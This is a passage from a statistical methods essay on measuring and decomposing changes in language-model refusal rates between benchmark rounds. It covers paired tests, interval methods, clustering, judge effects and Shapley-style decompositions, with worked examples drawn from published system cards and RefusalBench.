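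Translating a prompt can change its difficulty as much as rewriting it can. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translated questions with their English versions. On MGSM, a mathematics test, 48.3% of the questions differed significantly in difficulty, and the average difference was 1.14 logits. On the MMLU exam questions, 31.8% differed significantly, rising to 69% in Swahili. Refusals may not shift by the same amount, but a shift of 1.14 logits would change a refusal rate of 20% to 44% or 7%, depending on the direction.

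Anthropic's single-turn rates combine seven languages. Adding an eighth language to a benchmark like that could change its overall rate even if every model behaved as before. The safest approach is to treat each translation as a separate prompt and compare rounds only on the languages they share.

Sampling settings matter most for prompts that a model sometimes refuses. A model that refuses a prompt 30% of the time at a normal temperature may refuse it every time or never at temperature zero, where it nearly always picks its most likely wording. The rule for combining repeated runs can matter even more. With five independent runs at the normal temperature, the expected average refusal rate for this prompt is 30%. A rule that counts the prompt as refused when most runs are refusals would do so 16% of the time, and a rule that requires only one refusal would do so 83% of the time. Maintainers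 who change the rule can recalculate the old rounds if they have kept the label for every run.

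## How uncertain a change between rounds is

Two rounds rarely give exactly the same refusal rate, even when the prompts, model and judge are unchanged. Before maintainers explain a change, they need to know how large a change chance alone could produce. That depends on whether they want to draw conclusions about these prompts, this model or the whole market.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

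A change in refusal rate between rounds is uncertain because it depends on which prompts are in the benchmark, how the model happened to word its responses, which mistakes the judge made, and which models were chosen to represent the market. Collecting more data reduces some of this uncertainty but not all of it.

| Source of uncertainty | More prompts | More repeats of each prompt | More models |
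|---|---|---|---|
| Which prompts the authors chose | Reduce it | No effect | No effect |
| Random variation in responses | Reduce it | Reduce it | Reduce it in the average |
| A judge's occasional slips | Reduce it | Reduce it | Reduce it in the average |
| A judge's consistent errors | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Which models stand for the market | No effect | No effect | Reduce it |

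Slips and consistent errors need separate rows because running the judge again reveals only the slips. When Kaplan had a judge score the same 600 replies twice, the judge gave the same label 98.5% of the time. But a judge that mistakes hedged answers for refusals will make the same mistake on the second pass. Only human labels can reveal this kind of error, so the interval for a judge-corrected rate has to include the uncertainty in those labels.

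For one model, the variance of a refusal rate measured on $n$ prompts with $k$ responses to each is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat R)=\frac{B}{n}+\frac{W}{nk}$$

Here $B$ is the variance across prompts in the model's probability of refusing, and $W$ is the average variance of its responses to a single prompt. Suppose a model refuses 20% of the time, with $B=0.12$ and $W=0.04$. Running 100 prompts once each gives a standard error of 4.0 percentage points. Running each prompt five times reduces it only to 3.6, while using the same 500 calls on 500 different prompts reduces it to 1.8.

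Repeats help more if the maintainers care only about those 100 prompts. The term $B/n$ then drops out, and the standard error is 2.0 points with one response per prompt and 0.9 with five.

In Kaplan's comparisons, the judge's inconsistency accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability, and the models' randomness accounted for most of the rest. He concludes that adding questions would improve precision more than improving the judge. That holds for random error, but adding questions would not remove a judge's bias.

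Conclusions about the wider market are much less certain than conclusions about the models tested. Weidener and colleagues report a pooled refusal rate of 20.0% on benign prompts in RefusalBench, with a 95% interval of 18.8% to 21.2%. That interval treats more than 4,000 responses as independent. If the 19 models are instead treated as a sample from a wider market, the mean of their individual rates, 18%, has an interval of roughly 4% to 32%. This interval is wide because the models differ so much, so another thousand prompts would hardly narrow it. It still understates the uncertainty, because the models are not a random sample.

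### Testing the same prompts twice

Suppose one model answers 1,000 common prompts in both rounds, and its refusal rate falls from 12.0% to 10.2%.

| | Refused in second round | Answered in second round |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in first round | 80 | 40 |
| Answered in first round | 22 | 858 |

An unpaired test compares 120 refusals in 1,000 with 102 in 1,000, as if the rounds had used different prompts. It gives a p-value of about 0.20, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

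McNemar's test uses the fact that the prompts were the same. The 938 prompts with the same result in both rounds say nothing about the direction of change, so the test ignores them. It asks whether the other 62 split evenly. If the model's overall tendency to refuse had not changed, a prompt would be as likely to go from refused to answered as the other way, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact version of the test doubles the probability of 22 or fewer heads in 62 tosses:

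$$p=2\sum_{i=0}^{22}\binom{62}{i}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{62}\approx 0.03$$

Pairing also narrows the interval. If $b$ prompts changed in one direction and $c$ in the other, the standard error of the change is

$$SE=\frac{\sqrt{\,b+c-(b-c)^2/n\,}}{n}$$

The paired standard error is 0.79 points in the example, so the 95% interval for the fall is 0.3 to 3.3 points. The unpaired interval runs from a rise of 1.0 point to a fall of 4.6 points.

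A significant result shows that the labels changed, but not why. If the second round had a new judge, a difference in strictness between the two judges could produce the same result. The test also assumes that the prompts are independent, so ten rewordings of one question should not count as ten prompts.

OpenAI used the exact paired test in its May 2026 card for GPT-5.5 Instant, which compares the model with GPT-5.3 Instant on eight categories of disallowed content. The scores measure safe output rather than refusal, but the test works the same way. The 5.1-point fall in the sexual content score was significant, but the larger 7.7-point fall in the hate score was not. This can happen when categories contain different numbers of prompts, or when the results for many prompts change in both directions and the changes mostly cancel out. Readers could tell which explanation applies if developers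 published $b$ and $c$ for each category.

Elsewhere in the card, on a test for gender stereotypes, OpenAI infers from overlapping confidence intervals that the models do not differ. Checking for overlap is a poor substitute for a paired test. In the worked example, the paired test detects a change even though the separate intervals, 10.1% to 14.2% for the first round and 8.5% to 12.2% for the second, overlap by about two percentage points.

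Maintainers can also calculate in advance the smallest change they could reliably detect. Kaplan uses 2.8 standard errors, the change that a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time. In the example that is 2.2 points, so the test would miss a real fall of 1.8 points more than a third of the time. Halving the detectable change takes four times as many prompts. With only 35 harmful requests, the smallest change Kaplan could reliably detect was 11 to 23 points.

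A non-significant result therefore does not show that nothing changed. Kaplan shows how large a change might have been missed by reporting an equivalence bound, the smallest range centred on zero that contains the whole 90% interval. If another model's rate falls by 0.2 points with a standard error of 0.8, its 90% interval runs from a fall of 1.5 points to a rise of 1.1, so the bound is 1.5 points either way. Readers learn more from "any change was probably smaller than 1.5 points" than from "no significant change".

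### Clusters of prompts and models

Responses to the same prompt tend to agree, so five repeats contain less information than five responses to different prompts. If the correlation between repeats is $\rho$, then $N$ responses in groups of $k$ are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In the first example, $\rho$ is $B/(B+W)=0.75$, so 500 responses to 100 prompts are worth only 125.

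When Weidener and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 by majority vote, the split was 23 prompts to 0. Counting every repeat separately makes it 112 to 1, but the larger count comes mostly from the same 23 prompts, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. The choice makes no practical difference here, since a fair coin would give a split as lopsided as 23 to 0 only about once in four million trials. It would matter if the split were 5 to 0 by prompt, where the exact p-value is 0.06. Counting five repeats of each prompt separately would turn that into 25 to 0 and make weak evidence look very strong.

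Models can form clusters too, and RefusalBench shows how much this matters. Weidener and colleagues estimated how much more often Anthropic's models refused than other developers' models, controlling for task type and risk level. The odds of refusal, which are the probability of refusing divided by the probability of not refusing, were 21.03 times as high for Anthropic's models. The researchers calculated two 95% intervals for this odds ratio.

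| How the responses are grouped | 95% interval for the odds ratio | Equivalent refusal rate if other models refuse 20% |
|---|---|---|
| By prompt | 14.58 to 30.34 | 78% to 88% |
| By model | 5.70 to 77.55 | 59% to 95% |

The interval grouped by prompt shows how far the gap might move if we put new prompts of this kind to the same models. A customer choosing between two of the tested models needs this kind of interval. The interval grouped by model is for a broader estimate of the gap between Anthropic's models and other developers' models in general. The regression covered 18 models, only four of them Anthropic's, so the thousands of responses contain little information about this broader gap.

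Weidener and colleagues call the wider interval "the honest answer" on this point, and a second analysis supports them. It allowed each model and prompt to have its own tendency, and found about three times as much variance between models as between prompts. Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because methods of this kind tend to understate uncertainty when there are few clusters. Three of the four Anthropic models are also successive versions of Opus, so they are unlikely to be independent.

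A change between rounds is also less certain for models in general than for the models tested. Suppose ten models appear in both rounds, and their refusal rates fall by an average of 3 points, with the changes having a standard deviation of 6 points across models. With enough prompts, the maintainers can be nearly certain that these ten models refused less on average. But the 95% interval for the average change among models in general runs from a fall of 7.3 points to a rise of 1.3, and only testing more models would narrow it.

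### When refusals are very rare

Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) gives Claude Opus 4.1's over-refusal rate as 0.08% (± 0.09%). The lower end of that range is −0.01%, which is impossible for a rate.

Symmetrical margins like this usually come from the normal approximation:

$$\hat p\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The formula works well when a sample contains many refusals and many other responses. With only a few refusals, the distribution of possible counts is lopsided, and the formula estimates its spread from those few refusals. If a sample contains no refusals, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though the model's true refusal rate may be above zero.

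The Wilson interval solves this by testing each possible true rate $\theta$ in turn. It keeps $\theta$ if the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of it, and calculates the standard error from $\theta$ instead of from the observed rate. With $z=1.96$, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses the binomial distribution directly. It excludes any rate that has less than a 2.5% chance of producing a count at least as high as the observed one, or less than a 2.5% chance of producing a count at least as low. It is usually a little wider than necessary.

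| Refusals | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 3,800 | −0.01% to 0.17% | 0.03% to 0.23% | 0.02% to 0.23% |
| 0 in 1,000 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.38% | 0% to 0.37% |
| 1 in 75 | −1.3% to 3.9% | 0.2% to 7.2% | 0.03% to 7.2% |
| 75 in 75 | 100% to 100% | 95.1% to 100% | 95.2% to 100% |

Three refusals in 3,800 would give almost exactly the refusal rate and margin of error that Anthropic published for Opus 4.1. If those were the actual counts, the true rate could be nearly three times the published one.

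The last two rows are RefusalBench results for its 15 plainly dangerous prompts, each asked five times. Weidener and colleagues chose Wilson intervals, which work better for rates near 0 or 100%, because such rates are common in their data. But these intervals don't correct for clustering, since they treat the 75 responses as independent. If a model always gives the same response to the same prompt, 75 refusals in 75 responses are only as much evidence as 15 in 15, and the lower limit falls from 95.1% to 79.6%.

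Comparing two very low rates is harder still. The addendum reports a rate of 0.05% (± 0.07%) for the older Opus 4, which would be about two refusals, compared with three for Opus 4.1. Even if a successor to Opus 4.1 refused none of the prompts, only three results would change, giving an exact McNemar p-value of 0.25. Even if all the changes were in the same direction, at least six would be needed for significance at the 5% level. At a refusal rate of 0.08%, 7,500 prompts would produce six refusals on average.

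Anthropic's cards also give different over-refusal rates for the same model.

| Card | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 0.07% (± 0.07%) | Not yet released | Several |
| August 2025 | 0.05% (± 0.07%) | 0.08% (± 0.09%) | English |
| November 2025 | Not listed | 0.13% (± 0.03%) | Six |

Opus 4.1's reported refusal rate rose by more than half between August and November, nearly all of it because Anthropic added languages to the evaluation. Anthropic's November card lists rates of 0.29% in Arabic, 0.09% in English and 0.08% to 0.11% in the other four languages. The difference between August's 0.08% and November's 0.09% in English is probably rounding, since the August card lists 0.13% without extended thinking and 0.04% with it, which average 0.085%.

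The discrepancy is larger for harmful requests. In May, Anthropic reported that Opus 4 gave harmless responses to 98.43% (± 0.30%) of them, but the August card gives 97.27% (± 0.43%). These ranges do not overlap. Between the two cards, Anthropic replaced a small share of the prompts, added policy areas and limited the test to English. A margin of error covers chance variation within one version of a test, so it doesn't account for changes to the test.

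Translating prompts also creates clusters. The November card reports an over-refusal rate of 0.23% (± 0.03%) for Opus 4.5, and Anthropic notes that the increase over Opus 4.1 is consistent across languages. But the prompts are the same in all six languages. If Opus 4.5 refuses a question about chemical weapons in one language, it may also refuse it in the other five, so a margin of error that treated the six versions as independent would be too narrow.

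### Rerunning an unchanged model

The simplest way to check the formulas' assumptions is to run the same version of a model twice and compare the results. Any difference must come from chance or from how the benchmark ran the model.

Kaplan calls this a null test. He had all 40 versions of his two small open-weight models answer every question twice. On questions about whether a model would expand its own resources, the two runs typically differed by about 3 points, but the increases and decreases mostly cancelled out, so the average difference was 0.6 points. The 95% intervals wrongly excluded zero for 2 of the 40 versions, which is the expected 5%. They did so once on acceptance of human oversight and never on refusal of harmful requests. If intervals on unchanged models exclude zero much more than 5% of the time, the maintainers are leaving out some source of variation.

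Kaplan's intervals were reliable because he treated the six rewordings of each question in the first two sets as one unit. Treating 180 rewordings of 30 questions as 180 separate prompts would probably have made the intervals too narrow.

A rerun also shows how many individual prompts change result by chance. Kaplan cites self-disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0% from the 2023 study of ChatGPT by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who asked the same version the same questions again. At 7.0%, an unchanged model would give a different result on 70 of 1,000 prompts, so the 62 changes in the worked example would be unremarkable. The evidence that the model's rate fell comes entirely from the 40–22 split.

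At 2.8%, chance would explain only about 28 of the 62 changes. The model would then have changed its response to some prompts even if the 62 had split 31 to 31 and left the refusal rate the same. McNemar's test can't detect this kind of change because it only compares the number of changes in each direction. If a model started answering medical questions and refusing a similar number of legal ones, the test could miss the change, but a comparison with the rerun would show it.

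Maintainers should do the rerun on a different day, because anything unusual about a particular hour could affect both runs if they are done within it. They should also switch servers if their hosting allows it, since Kaplan found differences between servers. A few stable models are enough for a first estimate, as long as some of them refuse often. A model that refuses almost nothing will give nearly identical results in both runs, which shows little about the noise in a model that refuses more.

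### One regression for all the labels

Paired tests handle one model at a time. When models, prompts and judges all change but overlap in part, a single regression can use all the labels together. It extends the item response formula, which gave each model $m$ a tendency to refuse, $u_m$, and each prompt $p$ a readiness to trigger refusal, $v_p$:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\mu+u_m+v_p+a_t+g_j+h_{j,f(m)}$$

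$P$ is the probability that judge $j$ labels the response as a refusal, $\mu$ is an overall level, and $a_t$ is a shift shared by every model in round $t$. $g_j$ is the judge's general strictness, and $h_{j,f(m)}$ is any extra strictness or leniency towards models from family $f$, such as Claude or Llama. The last term is necessary because a change of judge can affect families differently. For example, SpeechMap's new judge lowered the "complete" share for several Claude models and raised it for Phi-3 Mini.

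The closest published framework is by Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Their examples use simulated scores from 1 to 10. In one, a fictional researcher wants to know which of two models answers questions better and whether an AI judge scores like she does. Both models answer 50 questions, and she and the judge each score all 100 answers. The formula for the underlying score is

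$$\phi=\beta_0+\beta_1X_{\text{grader}}+\beta_2X_{\text{model}}$$

$X_{\text{grader}}$ is +1 for the AI judge and −1 for the researcher, while $X_{\text{model}}$ is +1 for model A and −1 for model B. The gap between the graders is therefore $2\beta_1$, and the gap between the models is $2\beta_2$. The regression estimates show that the judge is stricter than the researcher and that model A is better than model B. The regression can separate the two effects because both graders scored both models.

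Now suppose the researcher had scored only model A and the judge only model B. Then $X_{\text{grader}}$ would equal $-X_{\text{model}}$ on every row, and the formula would reduce to

$$\phi=\beta_0+(\beta_2-\beta_1)X_{\text{model}}$$

The data could then determine only the difference $\beta_2-\beta_1$. If it were 0.5, model A might be better by 1 unit and the graders equally strict, or the models might be equally good and the researcher more generous by 1 unit. A benchmark that replaces all its models and its judge in the same round has this problem.

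Dubois and colleagues' formula has no term for the round, so maintainers would have to add one. The data would then need a separate overlap for each term in the formula.

| Term | Overlap needed to estimate it |
|---|---|
| Model, $u_m$ | Models linked by shared prompts and judges |
| Prompt, $v_p$ | Several models answering each prompt |
| Round, $a_t$ | The same models answering the same prompts in both rounds |
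| Judge, $g_j$ | Both judges labelling some of the same responses |
| Judge by family, $h_{j,f}$ | Both judges labelling responses from every family |

Nemotron 3 Ultra is second on the leaderboard that Applied Scientific Intelligence runs for its benchmark, RefusalBench, but a changed panel of judges scored it. That panel has not labeled responses from models that the original panel scored, and without this overlap nobody can tell how much of the result is due to the judges. Weidener and colleagues avoided this problem in their regression by leaving out Nemotron 3 Super, which also had different judges.

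Bayesian software can hide a missing overlap. It combines the data with prior assumptions about each term, so it will report an estimate for the judge and another for the round even if the data can't separate them. The split between the two then depends on the priors. Refitting the regression with much wider priors is a simple check, because an estimate that the data support will hardly change.

Priors are useful when there is only a little overlap. In one example, Dubois and colleagues assume that individual graders vary around an average for their type, human or AI. This pulls the estimate for a grader with few scores towards that average. In a refusal benchmark, a prior would similarly make an extreme estimate of $h_{j,f}$ less likely for a family with only one model. Priors also help when a group refuses everything. Anthropic's models refused every dual-use prompt in RefusalBench, so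 their coefficient in an ordinary regression could be infinite. Weidener and colleagues therefore refitted their regression without those prompts, which reduced the odds ratio from 21.03 to 12.91.

Like a linked series, the round term measures only a shift shared by models that ran in both rounds. If a new generation of models is more permissive, the difference would appear in the new models' own $u_m$ instead. Maintainers who want to know whether new models refuse less should compare the new models' $u_m$ with those of the models they replaced.

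The regression also makes the simplifying assumption that a judge shifts every model's log-odds by the same amount within a family. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. A model that truly refuses 1% of prompts will appear to refuse 5.9%, a shift of +1.8 in log-odds, while one that truly refuses 50% will appear to refuse 47.5%, a shift of −0.1. When refusal rates differ this widely, building the judge's sensitivity and specificity into the statistical model is better than relying on a single strictness term.

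### Many comparisons and few rounds

Testing more models for a change makes a false alarm more likely. If a benchmark has 20 models, none has changed, and each independent test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. For the eight categories in OpenAI's card, it would be 34% without a correction for multiple tests. OpenAI flagged two categories, and the chance of two or more false alarms would be only about 6%.

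The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Weidener and colleagues used it for their three pairwise comparisons of Opus versions, which lowered the threshold from 5% to 1.67%. The p-value of 0.03 in the worked example would fail the correction if the maintainers had tested one other model. Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection. With 20 tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, and stops at the first failure. For both methods, the number of tests should include every comparison the maintainers looked at, not only those they published.

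Picking out the largest change exaggerates it, just as choosing prompts by their results distorts a comparison. Kaplan first tested seven aspects of behaviour and chose two that had moved most. In that first run, harmful training lowered the score for one of them by about 18 points. When he wrote new questions for the same aspect, the drop was smaller, as he had expected, at 12 points. Maintainers who want to report the model that changed most should test it again and publish the second figure.

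A trend fitted to only a few rounds is also more uncertain than the usual multiplier of 1.96 implies. Suppose four yearly rounds report refusal rates of 30%, 26%, 27% and 23%. The best straight line falls by 2.0 points a round, with a standard error of 0.71. Estimating the line's height and slope uses up two of the four data points, which leaves two degrees of freedom to estimate the scatter. The correct multiplier for a 95% interval is therefore 4.30. The interval runs from −5.0 to +1.0, and the p-value is 0.11. Using 1.96 would give an interval from −3.4 to −0.6, which would wrongly suggest a clear decline.

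Having 100,000 responses in each round would not change this, because anything that affects a whole round, such as its roster or hosting, shifts all its responses together. Linking the rounds through shared models removes the effect of the roster but introduces new errors, which build up as more rounds are linked.

A change of judge makes the trend even less certain. If the judge changed after the second round, the maintainers need a third term for the jump between judges. The refusal rate fell by 4 points within each judge's pair of rounds, so the estimated slope doubles to −4 points a round, with an upward jump of 5 points at the switch. With only one degree of freedom left, the multiplier for a 95% interval rises to 12.7. These four rates fit the new line exactly, so the calculated standard error is zero, but that is not evidence that the slope is accurate. If the new judge relabeled the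 first two rounds, the extra term would be unnecessary.

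## Splitting a change into its parts and reporting it

A small benchmark may have too few overlapping labels for a regression, but its maintainers can still use arithmetic to split a change in the refusal rate between rounds into its parts. They start from the old round's rate, switch one thing at a time to its new version, and record how far the rate moves at each step.

### A ten-point fall

Suppose a benchmark tests models A, B and C in round 1 and B, C and D in round 2. Each round has 500 prompts, and 400 of them appear in both. Between the rounds, the maintainers replace the judge, and developers update B and C without changing their API names. The settings stay the same. The published refusal rate falls from 30% to 20%.

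To find out why, the maintainers relabel round 1 with the new judge, then recalculate the refusal rates for both rounds using only the prompts common to both. The table gives refusal rates in per cent.

| | A | B | C | D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 as published | 40 | 30 | 20 | | 30 |
| Round 1, new judge | 44 | 36 | 25 | | 35 |
| Round 1, new judge, common prompts | 42 | 34 | 23 | | 33 |
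| Round 2, new judge, common prompts | | 30 | 17 | 10 | 19 |
| Round 2 as published | | 32 | 18 | 10 | 20 |

The differences between neighbouring means are +5, −2, −14 and +1. The −14 comes from replacing A with D and from changes in B and C. Each model counts for a third of the mean, so replacing A contributes (10 − 42)/3, or −10.67 points. The changes in B and C contribute (30 − 34)/3 + (17 − 23)/3, or −3.33 points.

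| Change | Effect on the mean, in points |
|---|---|
| New judge | +5.00 |
| Dropping the retired prompts | −2.00 |
| Replacing A with D | −10.67 |
| Changes in B and C | −3.33 |
| Adding the new prompts | +1.00 |
| Total | −10.00 |

The refusal rates of B and C fell by 4 and 6 points, an average of 5. Their contribution to the overall change is less than 5 points because they make up only two-thirds of the roster.

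This fall does not appear in the published figures. B went from 30% to 32% and C from 20% to 18%, so the average for the matched panel did not change. The new judge added 5.5 points to the average and the change of prompts took off half a point, which together offset the 5-point fall in refusals.

Different models answered the retired and new prompts, so the −1 total of the two prompt effects doesn't mean that the new prompts are less likely to trigger refusals than the retired ones. In both rounds, the models refused the unshared prompts at a higher rate than the common ones, with 43% of retired prompts refused against 33% of common ones in round 1, and 24% of new prompts against 19% of common ones in round 2.

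### When D is A's successor

The −10.67 points can count as a roster effect or a behaviour effect, depending on the question. Suppose D is A's successor from the same developer. Someone who wants to know whether individual models changed should look only at B and C, and count A's replacement as a roster change.

For a customer of that developer, its current model went from refusing 42% of the common prompts to refusing 10%, a fall of 32 points. Averaged over the three developers, this is the same 10.67 points as before, but it now measures a change in behaviour. If the question is how the three developers' current models changed, the whole −14 is a change in behaviour.

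Suppose instead that A's developer has left the benchmark and D comes from a company new to it. The arithmetic is identical, but the −10.67 does not show whether any developer changed its models. Maintainers should decide which models count as successors before they see the results, because the choice determines whether they report a fall in behaviour of 5 points or 14.

### Why the order matters

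The calculation above switched the judge first. If the old judge is still available, the maintainers can instead switch judges last by having the old judge label round 2. Suppose the old judge gives B, C and D rates of 28%, 15% and 8%, a mean of 17%.

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 30% | 35% |
| Round 2 | 17% | 20% |

The new judge raises the measured refusal rate by 5 points in round 1 but only 3 in round 2, possibly because it labels more hedged answers as refusals and round 2's models hedge less. The judge's part of the change is therefore 5 points if the maintainers switch judges first and 3 if they switch last. The rest of the change is −15 points in the first case and −13 in the second.

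The order also affects the other parts. Suppose the old judge's refusal rates on the common prompts are 38%, 28% and 18% for A, B and C in round 1, and 26%, 14% and 8% for B, C and D in round 2.

| Change | Judge switched first | Judge switched last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New judge | +5.00 | +3.00 | +4.00 |
| Dropping the retired prompts | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Replacing A with D | −10.67 | −10.00 | −10.33 |
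| Changes in B and C | −3.33 | −2.00 | −2.67 |
| Adding the new prompts | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Total | −10.00 | −10.00 | −10.00 |

The refusal rates of B and C fell by an average of 5 points under the new judge and 3 under the old one. Because they fell under both, the fall is less likely to come from a judge's errors.

Banks have the same problem when they explain why this year's forecast of loan losses differs from last year's. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, describe walk analysis, in which analysts replace one input at a time and rerun the forecast. The parts add up to the total change in any order, because each intermediate result is added once and subtracted once. But the size of an input's part depends on which other inputs the analyst has already replaced.

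Their remedy is to average over every possible order:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{k!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(P_i^{\pi}\big)\Big]$$

Here $k$ is the number of changes, and $\pi$ is one of the $k!$ orders. $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of changes made before change $i$ in that order, and $v$ is how far the rate has moved from its starting point after a given set of changes. The average, $\phi_i$, is the Shapley value, from the theory of dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it.

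On the common prompts, the worked example has three changes (judge, roster, and updates to B and C), which can be made in six orders. Averaging over all six gives the same figures as the last column of the table, because each model's rate depends only on the judge and on what happened to that model.

Averaging began as a practical fix. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) credits the economist Anthony Shorrocks with showing in 2013 that it follows from the Shapley value, which is based on formal axioms.

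### Kitagawa, Oaxaca and Blinder

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this method for splitting the difference between two groups' rates into parts. One town can have a higher death rate than another because its people are older or because people of the same age die more often, and her method measures how much each contributes.

Her formula also works for a benchmark whose mix of prompts has changed. If $s_k$ is the share of prompts in category $k$ and $r_k$ is the refusal rate in that category, then

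$$R_2-R_1=\sum_k\frac{r_{k1}+r_{k2}}{2}\,(s_{k2}-s_{k1})+\sum_k\frac{s_{k1}+s_{k2}}{2}\,(r_{k2}-r_{k1})$$

The first sum is the effect of the change in prompt mix, and the second is the effect of the change in refusal rates. Suppose half the prompts in one round are medical and half are legal, and a model refuses 40% of the medical ones and 10% of the legal ones. Its overall rate is 25%. In the next round, only 20% of prompts are medical, and the model refuses 30% of those and still 10% of the legal ones, so its overall rate is 14%. Of the 11-point fall, 7.5 points come from the change in mix and 3.5 from the model refusing a smaller share of medical prompts.

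Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a regression version in 1973 to study wage differences, without knowing of Kitagawa's work. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that the regression version gives the same answer as hers when the outcome is yes or no, the explanatory variables are categories, and the regression is an ordinary linear one that averages the two groups' coefficients. Refusal labels and prompt categories meet the first two conditions, so maintainers don't need a regression for this step. Kitagawa's formula needs only each category's share and rate, so outsiders can apply it to any benchmark that publishes both.

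Kitagawa also had a version with a third part for the interaction between the two changes. In the worked example, changing the judge adds 5 points to round 1, and the other changes subtract 13 under the old judge. Together they make −8, so the interaction is the remaining −2 of the total change of −10. Averaging assigns half of the interaction to each part, so +5 becomes +4 and −13 becomes −14.

The formula needs every category's rate in both rounds. If the categories are models, A has no rate in round 2 and D has none in round 1. The maintainers have to pair A with D, as in the worked example, or run A again.

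*Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* (Das Gupta, 1993), a manual for the US Census Bureau, gives general formulas and computer programs for more than two causes or more than two rounds. Time series need separate treatment because averaged parts may not add up across rounds. For example, the judge's part of the change from round 1 to round 2 plus its part from round 2 to round 3 may not equal its part from round 1 to round 3.

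### When averaging hides a disagreement

An average is a fair summary of +5 and +3, but +4 and −4 average to zero, which would suggest that the new judge made no difference when it had substantially changed the refusal rate in both rounds.

Such reversals occur in real data. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the Oaxaca–Blinder method to study why men and women in intensive care died at different rates. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, men's death rate was 3.5 points higher. With women as the reference group, differences in the patients' condition on admission added 2.1 points to the gap. With men as the reference group, those differences reduced it by 0.7 points, although that figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

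Quintero and colleagues repeated the analysis on 139 subsets of the patients. With linear regression, at least one part changed sign in 27 subsets, but the reversal was significant at the 5% level in only two. With TabPFN, a more flexible pretrained model, there were 76 reversals, 19 of them significant. They therefore recommend reporting both directions, and they criticise averaging because it hides opposite signs.

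A change of judge could easily produce such a reversal on a refusal benchmark if it raised scores for some model families and lowered them for others, as SpeechMap's did. If the roster shifted from one group of families to the other between rounds, the part of the change due to the judge would be positive when measured on one round's models and negative when measured on the other's.

Maintainers who plan to keep the new judge should lead with the version that switches judges first, because it measures behaviour on the scale that later rounds will use. They should print the other version beside it. If the two versions differ in sign, they should say that the judge's effect depends on the models and report that effect for each model.

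### When a combination cannot be run

With $k$ changes there are $2^k$ combinations of old and new. The two rounds already supply two, so Mei and Lin count $2^k-2$ extra runs needed for an exact average. A benchmark that changes its judge, prompts, settings and models needs 14 extra runs. Two of these require only relabelling stored responses. The other 12 need six new sets of responses, some from old models that may no longer exist. In the worked example, nobody can run the new prompts on the old versions of B and C, because the developers have replaced them.

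Mei and Lin suggest treating changes that can't be separated as one. If a developer updated a model and its filter on the same day, the maintainers would report one part for both. Grouping related changes also saves runs when all the combinations are possible. Six changes need 62 extra runs, but only 30 if the maintainers pair them up and keep each pair together in every order. The results differ somewhat from the full average, so the maintainers should choose the groups before they see the results.

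Another option is to report a range for each part. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) calculates the lowest and highest value each part could take when some simulations are missing, and applies this to the effects of firing costs, tariffs and trade costs on unemployment and other outcomes. Some of the ranges are wide, but they allow a coherent split without the missing runs.

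Suppose the old judge in the worked example is no longer available. The maintainers know from saved anchor labels that it was more lenient than the new one, and they can defend a range of 15% to 20% for the refusal rate it would have reported in round 2. If the judge is switched last, its part of the change is then between 0 and 5 points. Averaging this with the known +5 points for switching it first gives a range of 2.5 to 5 points, which leaves −12.5 to −15 points for everything else.

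### Intervals for the parts

Each part has its own uncertainty, which a bootstrap can estimate without separate formulas. In *Standardization and decomposition of rates*, Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2000) split the difference in HIV infection rates between men and women among 7,378 people who injected drugs in the north-eastern United States. The rate was 2.79 points higher among men. Differences in age accounted for 1.93 points, differences in ethnicity for −0.04, and differences in infection rates within the same age and ethnic groups for 0.90. To get standard errors, the researchers drew 200 random resamples of the people and recalculated all three parts each time.

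For a refusal benchmark, the steps are:

1. Draw prompts at random with replacement, separately from the common, retired and new prompts. Each prompt brings along every model's responses in both rounds and both judges' labels. Rewordings of one question stay together.
2. Draw anchor responses in the same way, keeping the human label and both judges' labels together.
3. Recalculate each judge's sensitivity and specificity, the corrected rates and every part of the change.
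4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values for each part.

Wang and colleagues note that 50 to 200 resamples are enough for a standard error if the parts follow a roughly normal distribution. Estimating the ends of a 95% range takes more resamples because they depend on rare values.

Keeping all of a prompt's results together matters because models often change on the same prompts. Suppose that on the 400 common prompts, B switched from refusing to answering on 30 and from answering to refusing on 14, while for C these counts were 36 and 12. The average change in refusal rate would be −5 percentage points. Its 95% interval would run from −7.3 to −2.7 if the two models' changes were uncorrelated, and from −7.6 to −2.4 if their correlation were 0.3.

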